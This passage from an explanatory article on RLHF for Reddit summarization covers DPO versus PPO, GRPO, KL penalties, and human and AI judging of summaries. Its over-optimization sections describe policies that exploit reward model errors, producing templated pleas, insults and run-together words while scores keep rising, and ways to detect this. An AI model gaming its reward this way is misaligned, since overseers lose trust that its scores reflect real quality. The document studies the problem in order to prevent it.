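$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

A labeler's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same post, and Z is the same for both summaries, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the usual reward-model loss and got a loss for the policy itself:

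$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

If training has doubled the probability of the chosen summary and halved that of the rejected one, the expression in brackets is β ln 4. With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for Reddit, this equals ln 2. Under the policy, the implied probability that a labeler would prefer the chosen summary is then two-thirds, and the loss is about 0.41.

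Each training step raises the probability of the chosen summary and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs the policy still ranks wrongly. This weighting is essential. When the researchers used a simpler loss without it, the model filled its Reddit summaries with the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

DPO needs only two models in memory, the policy and the fixed supervised model, and the policy doesn't have to generate summaries during training. But DPO learns only from summaries that labelers have already compared. PPO can also use posts without labels, and its reward model scores new summaries as the policy changes.

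### How DPO compared with PPO on Reddit posts

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on OpenAI's comparisons, starting from the same supervised version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They had GPT-4 choose between each model's summaries and the posters' own. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%, which was PPO's best result. At high temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best result was also higher than best-of-N's. Ordinary supervised training on the summaries labelers preferred brought no significant improvement, so the rejected summaries must contain useful information.

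When people compared the two models directly, they preferred DPO's summaries, sampled at temperature 0.25, to PPO's at temperature 0 in 58% of 272 judgments. The standard error is about three points, so the preference is probably real, though modest. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when it also asked for concision. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it came closer to human judgments. That was sensible, but the 54% result is weak evidence by itself, since changing the prompt moved it by seven points.

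The result also depends on how good the PPO model was. PPO has many more settings than DPO, and the inventors of DPO ran both methods. They say they hardly tuned β for DPO, and more tuning might have improved its results further.

They did make a cleaner comparison on another task, in which models wrote positive film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 training runs of several methods, DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier's scores. This is good evidence that PPO often falls short of the best policy for its own objective. It doesn't show which method handles errors in human labels better, and the less accurate rewards that Huang and colleagues got from DPO are a reason to doubt DPO on that point. For a team with a fixed set of comparisons and a small budget, DPO is still the natural method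 to try first.

### From summaries to general assistants

OpenAI soon applied the same three stages to a much wider range of requests. InstructGPT, a 2022 model that follows written instructions, began with supervised training on roughly 10,000 examples. OpenAI then trained a reward model with 33,000 prompts and ran PPO with 31,000. Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano worked on both projects. Lambert describes this three-stage process as the standard recipe when ChatGPT was released, and later developers added more stages and far more data. In 2024, the open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million supervised examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

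By 2026, many developers had dropped the value network. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average. The clipped ratio and the KL penalty remain, although the penalty is now usually a separate part of the loss. Some newer variants also change the clip, because it can stop a model from learning rare but important tokens. Much of the reward now comes from automatic checks of mathematics and code, while learned reward models still score qualities that only people can judge. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers train a set of specialists this way and then train a single final model to reproduce their behavior.

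## Finding the point where more optimization makes summaries worse

PPO trains the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. At first, people also like the summaries better, but with more training the score can keep rising while people's opinion of the summaries falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. To find out when it happens, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained some policies too far.

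### Why the reward model misleads

Even a reward model with purely random errors would overstate the improvement. Suppose its score is a summary's true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing high-scoring summaries then selects for noise as much as for quality, so when the score rises by 2, quality rises by only 1 on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that this alone can't make summaries worse, because a higher score still means higher expected quality.

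More optimization makes summaries worse only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. The reward model learned from a limited range of summaries, and its training did not correct the scores it gives to other text. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to summaries ending with a request for advice may also give higher scores to summaries with several pleas for help in a row, because no labeler has marked such a summary down.

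OpenAI trained the reward model in this experiment on 47,145 comparisons, but only 2,599 of them (5.5%) included a summary from a policy optimized with PPO. All of those summaries came from one early policy, which was just 1.8 nats from its supervised model.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more comparisons of the same kind would not completely solve the problem. A reward model can't fit every possible summary perfectly, so training makes it most accurate on the kind of text it sees most. Even with unlimited labels for the supervised model's summaries, it could still misjudge summaries from an optimized policy.

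### Training with weaker and weaker penalties

The OpenAI team used the 1.3B reward model from the third round of labeling, which had about three-quarters as much data as the final one. It trained PPO policies against this model with different penalty coefficients and asked labelers to compare their summaries with the posters' own. The paper's appendix lists three policies trained against this reward model:

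| Penalty coefficient β | Divergence from the supervised model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 nats |
| 0.07 | 9.4 nats |
| 0.05 | 19.0 nats |

Halving the coefficient increased the divergence fivefold. The most heavily optimized policy in the experiment reached 250 nats. Because summaries had at most 48 tokens, a typical token was at least 180 times as likely under this policy as under the supervised model. For the final 6.7B policy, which reached 14 nats, the same calculation gives a factor of only about 1.3.

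With light optimization, labelers preferred the summaries more often than before. With more optimization, their preference fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with labelers' preferences, so people tended to like the higher-scoring summaries less.

The peak's position applies only to this reward model. The final policies also used a β of 0.05 and ended 18 and 14 nats from their supervised models, but the team did not publish a similar PPO experiment with the final reward models.

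The study did use the three policies in the table to improve those reward models. In nearly half of the last round's comparisons, both summaries came from these policies. The final reward models therefore learned from human judgments of summaries from policies up to about 19 nats from the supervised model, roughly as far from it as the final policies were.

### What over-optimized summaries look like

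Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries from the 250-nat policy. One summarizes a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It then describes the harm to his fitness and studies, and ends with a plea for help.

All eight summaries follow nearly the same template, in which someone stubbornly or obsessively does something that harms two areas of life. They all misspell "thought" the same way, contain the same insult and end with a plea that includes "pls".

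The team noted that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, but in some of them the template changes the story. In one case, the poster's own summary describes a girlfriend who is secretive on social networks, whereas in the policy's summary she snoops through someone else's things.

The closing pleas are consistent with a bias in the final 1.3B reward model, which tended to score summaries higher when they had an added "What should I do?" The earlier reward model probably had the same bias, and strong optimization turned the plea into a fixed ending.

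Huang and colleagues ran into over-optimization by accident in their reproduction. Two of their 1B policies ended about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model, even though they used the usual β of 0.05. The average penalties at those distances are 2.5 and 4.25, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that. GPT-3.5 preferred these policies' summaries to the posters' own less than 20% of the time. One of the policies had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

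The judge was a language model, but people are very unlikely to have liked such text better. A standard penalty coefficient doesn't guarantee that a policy will stay close to the supervised model. The 1B reward model was also the least accurate of the three in the reproduction, which probably made its errors easier to exploit.

### Best-of-N with reward models and with ROUGE

The OpenAI team also increased the optimization with best-of-N, sampling up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the 1.3B supervised model and keeping the one that scored highest. It tried four scoring functions: the final 1.3B and 6.7B reward models, the earlier 1.3B reward model, and ROUGE. The different scales of ROUGE and the reward models didn't matter because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the summaries.

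Optimizing for ROUGE reached its peak sooner than optimizing for any of the reward models, and at a much lower win rate. The summaries also seemed to get worse much faster after the peak. ROUGE did worse even though it compares every candidate with the poster's own summary, which the reward models don't see.

Even the largest N was a mild test for the reward models. By the team's formula, best-of-2,048 is only 6.6 nats from the supervised model, a small fraction of the distance PPO can cover.

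PPO had to move further from the supervised model than best-of-N did to reach the same reward and similar human judgments. Best-of-N only chooses among summaries that the supervised model writes, while PPO changes the policy in many steps, some of which move it further from the supervised model without improving the score.

Gao and colleagues found the same difference and concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. The reward model's score worked better. At first, PPO needed a larger increase in that score to match best-of-N in true quality, but it eventually reached a higher peak in quality.

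### The divergence formula and its correction

Stiennon and colleagues calculated the divergence of best-of-N from the supervised model with the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 8 this gives 2.08 − 0.88, or 1.2 nats. For N = 64 it gives 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.2 nats.

The formula follows from the summaries' ranks. Let u be the share of the supervised model's summaries that score lower than a given one. For a single random summary, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its probability density is N u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 summaries must all rank lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

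$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula doesn't include the reward model, so it gives the same divergence for every post and every scoring function. Many later papers treated it as exact.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper bound. Its derivation treats ranks as continuous, which assumes that the model never writes the same summary twice. In practice the model can produce duplicates, which don't add new options to choose from.

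Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with a probability of 0.5, one of which is better. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N draws produce it, which has a probability of 1/2^N. As N grows, the policy comes closer to always returning the better output. Its divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing:

| N | True divergence | Formula |
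|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 |

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. The formula is therefore nearly exact when N²δ is far below 1. At N = 64, the error is below 0.00001 nats if the most likely summary of a post has a probability of at most one in a billion, but it could be as large as 0.8 nats if that probability is one in 10,000.

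The study's values of 1.2 and 3.2 nats are probably close for most posts, because a model sampling 30 or 40 tokens at a temperature of 0.7 rarely produces the same summary twice. They may be too high for a post with one obvious summary. The correction can only lower the divergence of best-of-N, which makes the difference between it and PPO larger.

### Scaling laws for over-optimization

Measuring the whole curve with human raters is expensive because each point takes many comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and the researchers used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the smaller models and tracked how the large model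 scored the policy's answers.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in the true score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and the method. A larger a means faster initial improvement, and a larger b means an earlier decline. Best-of-N peaks at d = a/2b and loses all its improvement at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and loses all its improvement at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. For example, if a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-N would peak at 6.25 nats and be no better than the original policy at 25 nats.

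Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several on their data, so the good fit is partly a result of the selection. There is stronger evidence for the best-of-N formula, because they chose it using values of N up to 1,000 and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

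Policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same true score at a given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they use a large reward model in place of human judges. That model is also a language model trained on comparisons, so the small reward models may share errors with it that people would notice. Summaries could therefore start getting worse sooner than the curves suggest.

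DPO and similar methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods. A quadratic in d, as in the best-of-N law, fit about as well, so the formula's exact form is less certain.

A team also needs to know how far a policy can safely move with the comparisons it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence allowed, the improvement grows roughly in proportion to

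$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

The square root arises because the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and choosing it takes about ln N nats of KL divergence. Once K exceeds ln M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide further changes, and the policy risks over-optimization. The rule fit well in tests of best-of-N and a related way of reweighting outputs, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70B reward model in place of people.

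For the 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's paper, ln M is about 11. Doubling the number of comparisons would add only 0.7 nats to the useful range and about 3% to the improvement. The final policies moved 14 and 18 nats, both above 11, but this doesn't establish that they went too far, because the rule leaves out constant factors and PPO uses more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

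The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's summaries, as OpenAI did between rounds. Researchers have recently tried to get some of the same benefit without new labels.

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old comparisons at intervals during PPO. They give each pair of summaries a weight based on how much more or less likely the current policy is to write it than the supervised model was. They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original supervised model. They tested this on OpenAI's Reddit posts, with an 8B reward model supplying the training labels and judging the results. The table shows the win rates against the posters' summaries:

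| Policy | Ordinary training | With a retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B (GRPO) | 64.9% | 79.8% |

These improvements are large, but the weights may account for little of them. Because the raw weights vary enormously, the researchers raise them to the power of 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times less likely still keeps about 99% of its weight. In a separate test, moving the penalty's reference point alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, but the four-point difference could be partly chance because each method was run only once.

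*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a method that updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model receives the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the policy uses to represent the text. The method treats the highest- and lowest-scoring of several summaries as a new comparison and uses it to adjust a small part of the reward model. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 75.2% to 81.0% with GRPO and from 75.3% to 81.6% with RLOO, a similar algorithm.

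The new comparisons come from the reward model's own scores, so using them could reinforce its errors. When the researchers updated the reward model's output layer this way without the policy's hidden states, the win rate dropped to about 67%, so the extra information from the policy seems essential.

### Noticing the turning point

The reward model's score keeps rising after summaries start getting worse, so it can't be used to find the turning point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the same problem in training on medical questions, where the reward came from a list of grading criteria. The reward score and a more reliable score rose together until about step 240, when the reliable score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the reward score had climbed to 72% but the reliable score had fallen, so testing only the final model would have missed the better one from step 240.

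The most dependable check for summaries is the one OpenAI used, in which people compare summaries from several checkpoints, or several penalty strengths, with the posters' own. Each checkpoint also has a predicted win rate, which is the sigmoid of the reward model's score for the policy's summary minus its score for the poster's, averaged over the posts. If the actual win rate falls increasingly below the prediction, the policy has started to exploit the reward model's errors. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is too large to find the exact peak but small enough to detect a serious decline.

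Between rounds of human judgment, a second reward model trained on different comparisons can serve as a check that costs less than more human labels. If scores rise only on the reward model used in training, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to that model. This check will miss errors that both models share.

A model can get worse even when its KL divergence is low. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45. The training reward rose over those steps, and the recorded divergence was still below 0.01. The paper also tracks the correlation between training reward and true accuracy, which stayed near zero. Tracking this correlation requires known answers, so for summaries it would require regular human ratings.

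Reading a few dozen summaries of different posts is quick and can reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. Repeated phrases unrelated to the posts, like the pleas in OpenAI's examples, are a strong sign that training has gone too far. A team that saved the policy at regular intervals can go back to the checkpoint whose summaries people liked best.

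## Comparing the summaries with human references and larger models

For the final test, Stiennon and colleagues had each model summarize posts from the held-out set, writing one summary per post at temperature 0. Labelers then chose between that summary and the poster's own TL;DR. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which labelers chose its summary.

| Model | Training | Win rate against the posters' summaries |
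|---|---|---|
| 13B | Supervised | 43% |
| 1.3B | Human feedback | 61% |
| 6.7B | Human feedback | about 70% |

Labelers preferred the posters' summaries to those of the largest model, which OpenAI's blog post lists at 12 billion parameters. However, they preferred the summaries of a model one-tenth that size to the posters' own.

These win rates don't compare the two models directly, but the Bradley–Terry model, which the team also used for its reward, gives a rough estimate. The log odds are 0.45 for the 1.3B model and −0.28 for the 13B model. The difference of 0.73 implies that labelers would choose the smaller model's summary about 67% of the time.

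Labelers' mistakes pull every win rate toward 50%. Any two of them agreed on 73% of these comparisons. If their errors are independent, each labeler picks the better summary about 84% of the time, so even a model that was better on every post would win only 84%. If a model is better on a share s of the posts, its win rate is

$$0.84\,s + 0.16\,(1 - s)$$

By this formula, the 6.7B human-feedback model wrote a better summary than the poster on about 80% of posts, the 1.3B model on about two-thirds, and the 13B supervised model on about 40%. These figures are rough because real posts vary in difficulty, but the true differences between the models are probably larger than the differences in their win rates.

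OpenAI concluded that human feedback is a cheaper way to get a good model for a specific task than making the model bigger. The conclusion is most convincing for a summarizer that many people will use, because a 1.3B model needs about a tenth of the larger model's computation per token. For a small job, the thousands of hours of labeling could easily cost more than running the larger model.

### Ratings on four scales

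A win rate doesn't explain why people prefer a summary. Labelers therefore also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales, with written descriptions of some scores:

| Scale | Meaning of a 4 | Meaning of a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | An important piece of information is missing | Nothing important is missing |
| Accuracy | A substantial claim is absent from the post or contradicts it | Nothing is false or misleading |
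| Coherence | Mistakes or odd phrasing make it somewhat hard to follow | Completely clear |
| Overall quality | Acceptable, with a lot of room for improvement | Excellent |

Any unsupported claim, however small, limited a summary to 5 for accuracy.

The human-feedback models had higher ratings than the supervised models on all four scales, with the largest gain in coverage. Coherence was high for every model. Models with better coverage also tended to have better overall ratings. But coverage is easier to achieve in a longer summary, and the human-feedback models wrote longer ones.

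Labelers gave the top overall score to 45% of the 6.7B human-feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the summaries the posters wrote. The supervised model learned to imitate the posters, so its similar result is to be expected. OpenAI noted that some of the human-feedback model's summaries were still inaccurate.

### One post and seven summaries

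Stiennon and colleagues published a few randomly chosen posts with every summary and its ratings. In one, a 20-year-old woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she has no shifts this week. The boss likes to say that employees should be scared of her. The woman asks how to make up for the mistake.

| Source of the summary | Content | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy | Coherence |
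|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poster | The forgotten schedule, the week without shifts, and how to apologize to a "scary/intimidating" boss | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6.7B human feedback | The forgotten schedule, the week without shifts, and how to make up for it | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 1.3B human feedback | The forgotten schedule and how to make up for it | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 6.7B supervised | The forgotten schedule, but with shifts in "the wrong week" | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
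| First two sentences of the post | The two women's ages and the two jobs | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 6.7B pretrained | Only that she "royally screwed up" and doesn't know what to do | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Title of the post | That she made a mistake with her boss and wants advice | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The supervised model made up a fact, since the woman has no shifts. The labeler's 5 for accuracy was generous, because the error concerns the main consequence of the woman's mistake. The title and the pretrained model's summary each got full marks for accuracy and coherence but only 2 overall. A vague summary is easy to read and rarely wrong, so high scores for accuracy and coherence alone don't show that a summary is good.

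The poster wrote the best summary of this post, but not of every post. In another, an 18-year-old wonders whether the girl he has been seeing considers it a relationship. His own summary calls their feelings "obviously mutual", which he doubts in the post, and the labeler gave it 4 for accuracy. Both human-feedback models got 7 on every scale. The supervised model repeated the title almost word for word and got 2 overall. On a third post, about a boyfriend who plays too many video games, the poster, the supervised model and both human-feedback models all got full marks.

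Across these three posts, the average overall rating was 6.3 for the posters' summaries and for each human-feedback model's, and 4.0 for the supervised model's. Three posts are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that the supervised model occasionally failed badly rather than being slightly worse on every post.

### How good the posters' summaries were

The human references are notes that Reddit users added to their own posts, so a summary can beat them without being better than a person could write. The users may have assumed that readers could look at the post above the note, but the labelers judged how well a summary would inform someone who saw nothing else. On the beach-date post, the 6.7B human-feedback model avoided the misleading suggestion that the man was newly single and correctly called it his first ever date, but it left out the girl and used some of its limited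 space to write "Thanks!"

OpenAI acknowledged in its blog post that its models had "likely not reached human-level performance" because the references were not the best possible summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a later paper by a team with six of the same researchers, added that Reddit TL;DRs are often poor summaries.

For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired experienced annotators to write ideal summaries of posts from the same dataset, with the same limit of 48 tokens. Evaluators preferred these summaries to the posters' own 72% of the time, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

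The paid writers beat the posters about as often as OpenAI's 6.7B model did. The two studies used different posts and judges, so this doesn't prove that the model wrote as well as the paid writers. The model's win rate also falls to about 65% when adjusted for length. But the similar results show that an ordinary careful writer can beat the posters, so the model's win rate isn't evidence of superhuman ability.

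The posters' summaries were still a meaningful standard. Even after a 13B model was trained on more than 100,000 of them, evaluators preferred the posters' summaries to the model's more often than not.

### The missing comparison with better demonstrations

The human-feedback models learned from thousands of hours of careful labeling, while the supervised models learned only from the posters' notes. The 18-point difference between the 1.3B and 13B models may therefore come partly from better data rather than from learning by comparison. The team did not train a supervised model on careful summaries (called demonstrations) from its own labelers, which would have separated the two effects.

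OpenAI ran a test of this kind a year later, in the book project. The same labelers wrote summaries of short sections of books and compared summaries written by models. The researchers then trained models with 6 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two kinds of data. A comparison took about a third as long as a demonstration, which makes it possible to express the cost of each mixture in demonstrations:

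| Human-feedback model's data | Equivalent labeling time | Supervised model's data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 6,700 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations | About equal |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 13,300 demonstrations | 20,000 demonstrations | Human feedback clearly better |

In both cases the human-feedback model needed a third less labeling time. Each additional demonstration helped less, and beyond about 10,000 it was much more efficient to collect comparisons. The researchers also told labelers to judge each summary's quality given its length, so a preference for longer summaries is less likely to explain the result.

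At the same ratio of three comparisons to one written summary, the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit study correspond to about 21,600 summaries. This is close to the largest number in the book experiment, where comparisons had a clear advantage. A supervised model trained on careful Reddit summaries would therefore probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. The ratio could differ for Reddit posts, which are shorter and easier to summarize than passages from novels.

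Scheurer and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts by writers they paid, and compared its output with summaries by the same kind of writer. They also tried a method that learns from written criticism. An annotator described the worst flaw in a model's summary, and a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions rewrote the summary five times. The same model then picked the rewrite that best dealt with the criticism, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on the chosen rewrites.

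| Method | Win rate against the paid writers |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3 with no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on that model's first attempts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on the paid writers' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the rewrites | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Training on good human summaries was hardly better than training on a model's first attempts. Training on the rewrites worked better than either, which surprised Scheurer and colleagues because the human summaries were of higher quality. The difference is small compared with the standard errors of 1.7 points, but it appeared at every dataset size they tried. GPT-3's lower loss on the rewrites suggests they were easier to imitate, which may explain the difference.

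The posters' own summaries beat the paid writers' 28% of the time, almost the same rate as the model trained to imitate those writers (28.9%). This suggests that the model was only about as good as the posters, though it was 26 times the size of the OpenAI model that beat the posters' summaries 70% of the time. The test was somewhat unfair to imitation because the training set was small and the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, although OpenAI had found that temperatures near 0 worked best for supervised models.

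Training on comparisons worked much better in the same study. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons was used to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following GPT-3. This method beat all those that relied on fine-tuning alone, partly because it used more computation to generate 64 summaries per post instead of one.

The book experiment is the stronger evidence because it accounted for labeling time. Both studies support OpenAI's view that a model learns something from comparisons that it doesn't learn from imitation, at least once it can write a reasonable summary. We still don't know how large the advantage would have been on the original Reddit task.

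### What the peer reviewers objected to

The most common complaint in the four reviews of OpenAI's paper that NeurIPS published was that the method was not new. Two reviewers pointed out that the team had scaled up the method from the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, which the team openly admitted. One of them still favored publication because of the strong results and the new dataset. That was a sound judgment, because the 2019 method had produced a model that mostly copied, and the new paper showed that nearly the same method could produce good summaries with better labels and larger models.

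One reviewer asked whether the team had tested its claim that collecting labels in batches works better than collecting them during training. The team had changed too many other things at the same time to show that batching was better.

The same reviewer doubted the team's criticism of ROUGE. Since the human-feedback models had both high human ratings and high ROUGE scores, the reviewer suggested that the two might be correlated and that training on ROUGE might have worked as well. The results on Reddit don't support this. At temperature 0, the human-feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, although people clearly preferred them. Selecting summaries by ROUGE had also worked poorly in the team's best-of-N tests.

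Reviewers also wanted more comparisons with other systems, particularly PEGASUS and the 2019 model. Stiennon and colleagues cited a limited budget for human evaluation. This is a reasonable excuse for leaving out PEGASUS, whose weaker results on similar posts were already known, but not for leaving out the 2019 model, which OpenAI had built itself. Asking the new labelers to judge that model's summaries would have shown directly whether they liked copying less than the old labelers did.

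Another objection was practical. One reviewer noted that many researchers could not afford to train such a model.

After reading the team's response, one reviewer raised the paper's score from 6 to 7. Another, who had found the paper badly organized and too dependent on its appendix, wrote "I completely underestimated this work" and raised it from 2 to 6.

### Would other people agree with the labelers?

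OpenAI's labelers both provided the comparisons that trained the reward model and evaluated the policy's summaries. The policy may therefore have learned the particular preferences of about 80 people, whom the researchers had selected and trained to agree with their own judgments.

Google researchers also tested this approach in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained a reward model on OpenAI's comparisons and used it to optimize a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. People ranked summaries from different sources, with no ties allowed. They preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to the posters' own 80% of the time and to a supervised model's 73% of the time.

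A different company ran this experiment, using a different language model, algorithm and set of evaluations from the original but the same training comparisons. This is strong evidence that the preferences in OpenAI's data are not peculiar to its labelers. The 80% is higher than OpenAI's 70%, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

### The reproduction and its AI judge

Huang and colleagues reproduced the study in 2024 without human evaluators. They had GPT-3.5 choose between each model's summary and the poster's. They asked it which summary better covered the most important points without irrelevant details, and told it to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence.

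GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B Pythia model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. Win rates generally rose with model size, except for the two over-optimized 1B models. The 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

The reproduction confirms OpenAI's findings that training with human feedback improved on supervised training and that larger models benefited more reliably. The reproduction doesn't show that Pythia 6.9B was better than OpenAI's 6.7B model, because GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's labelers could give different win rates for the same summaries. The comparison with OpenAI's 1.3B model is more informative because GPT-3.5 judged the summaries from all the models compared, although the two Pythia models were at least twice its size.

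Different AI judges can give very different results. Two of the later studies of over-optimization each trained a 2.8B Pythia model on this task by a standard method. One reported a win rate of 47% against the posters' summaries, judged by an 8B reward model, and the other reported 75%, judged by GPT-4. The training differed too, so the judge may not explain the whole gap, but the two percentages alone could easily mislead a reader. Rafailov and colleagues found that even the wording of the prompt mattered when GPT-4 compared DPO with PPO.

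### How to get a usable judgment from a language model

The Google researchers studied AI judges in more detail because they wanted to replace the labelers who supply training data. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They gave a language model instructions, a post and two numbered summaries.
2. They asked it to explain which summary was better and why.
3. They added this explanation to the prompt and read off the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its answer.
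4. They repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results.

The last step corrects for position bias, the tendency to favor a summary because of where it appears. Suppose the model gives summary A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first but 40% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 55%, which is almost no preference, though a single query would have suggested a clear one. The bias was strongest in small models. Huang and colleagues instead put each pair in random order, which requires half as many queries and removes the bias from the overall win rate, but not from individual judgments.

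Asking the model for an explanation consistently brought its judgments closer to people's. The Google team measured this by counting how often the model and a labeler picked the same summary. They used only comparisons where the labeler had been highly confident, which are easier than average, so the agreement rates probably overstate how often the two would agree on close cases.

The human evaluations of the trained summarizers are more convincing. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to the posters' own 79% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained on human labels. In direct comparisons, each model won half the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Adding AI labels to the human labels brought no further improvement, which suggests that the two contain much the same information.

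The AI labeler didn't need to be larger than the model it was teaching. With a labeler of the same size, people still preferred the trained model to the supervised one 68% of the time. The team also tried removing the reward model and having the small labeler rate each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability P(i) that the labeler gave to each number i:

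$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

The researchers then rescaled it to between −1 and 1. People preferred this version to the supervised model 74% of the time, and to the version with a reward model and the same small labeler 60% of the time.

AI judgments are therefore close to people's on average for short Reddit summaries. They are riskier as a final test, especially when the same model, or a similar one, also supplied the reward. Optimization can exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently, and the judge will then score the result as an improvement. OpenAI had a milder form of this problem because it used the same labelers for training and testing, though about 80 people are less likely to share every mistake. Google avoided the problem by having people make the final judgment.

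A newer judge than GPT-3.5 would probably be better at noticing errors such as the supervised model's "wrong week", which require a careful check against the post. But its win rates would not be comparable with those from the old judge. Researchers who switch judges should also have the new one evaluate an older model, as Huang and colleagues did with OpenAI's, and have people judge a few hundred of the same pairs.

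## Separating quality from length

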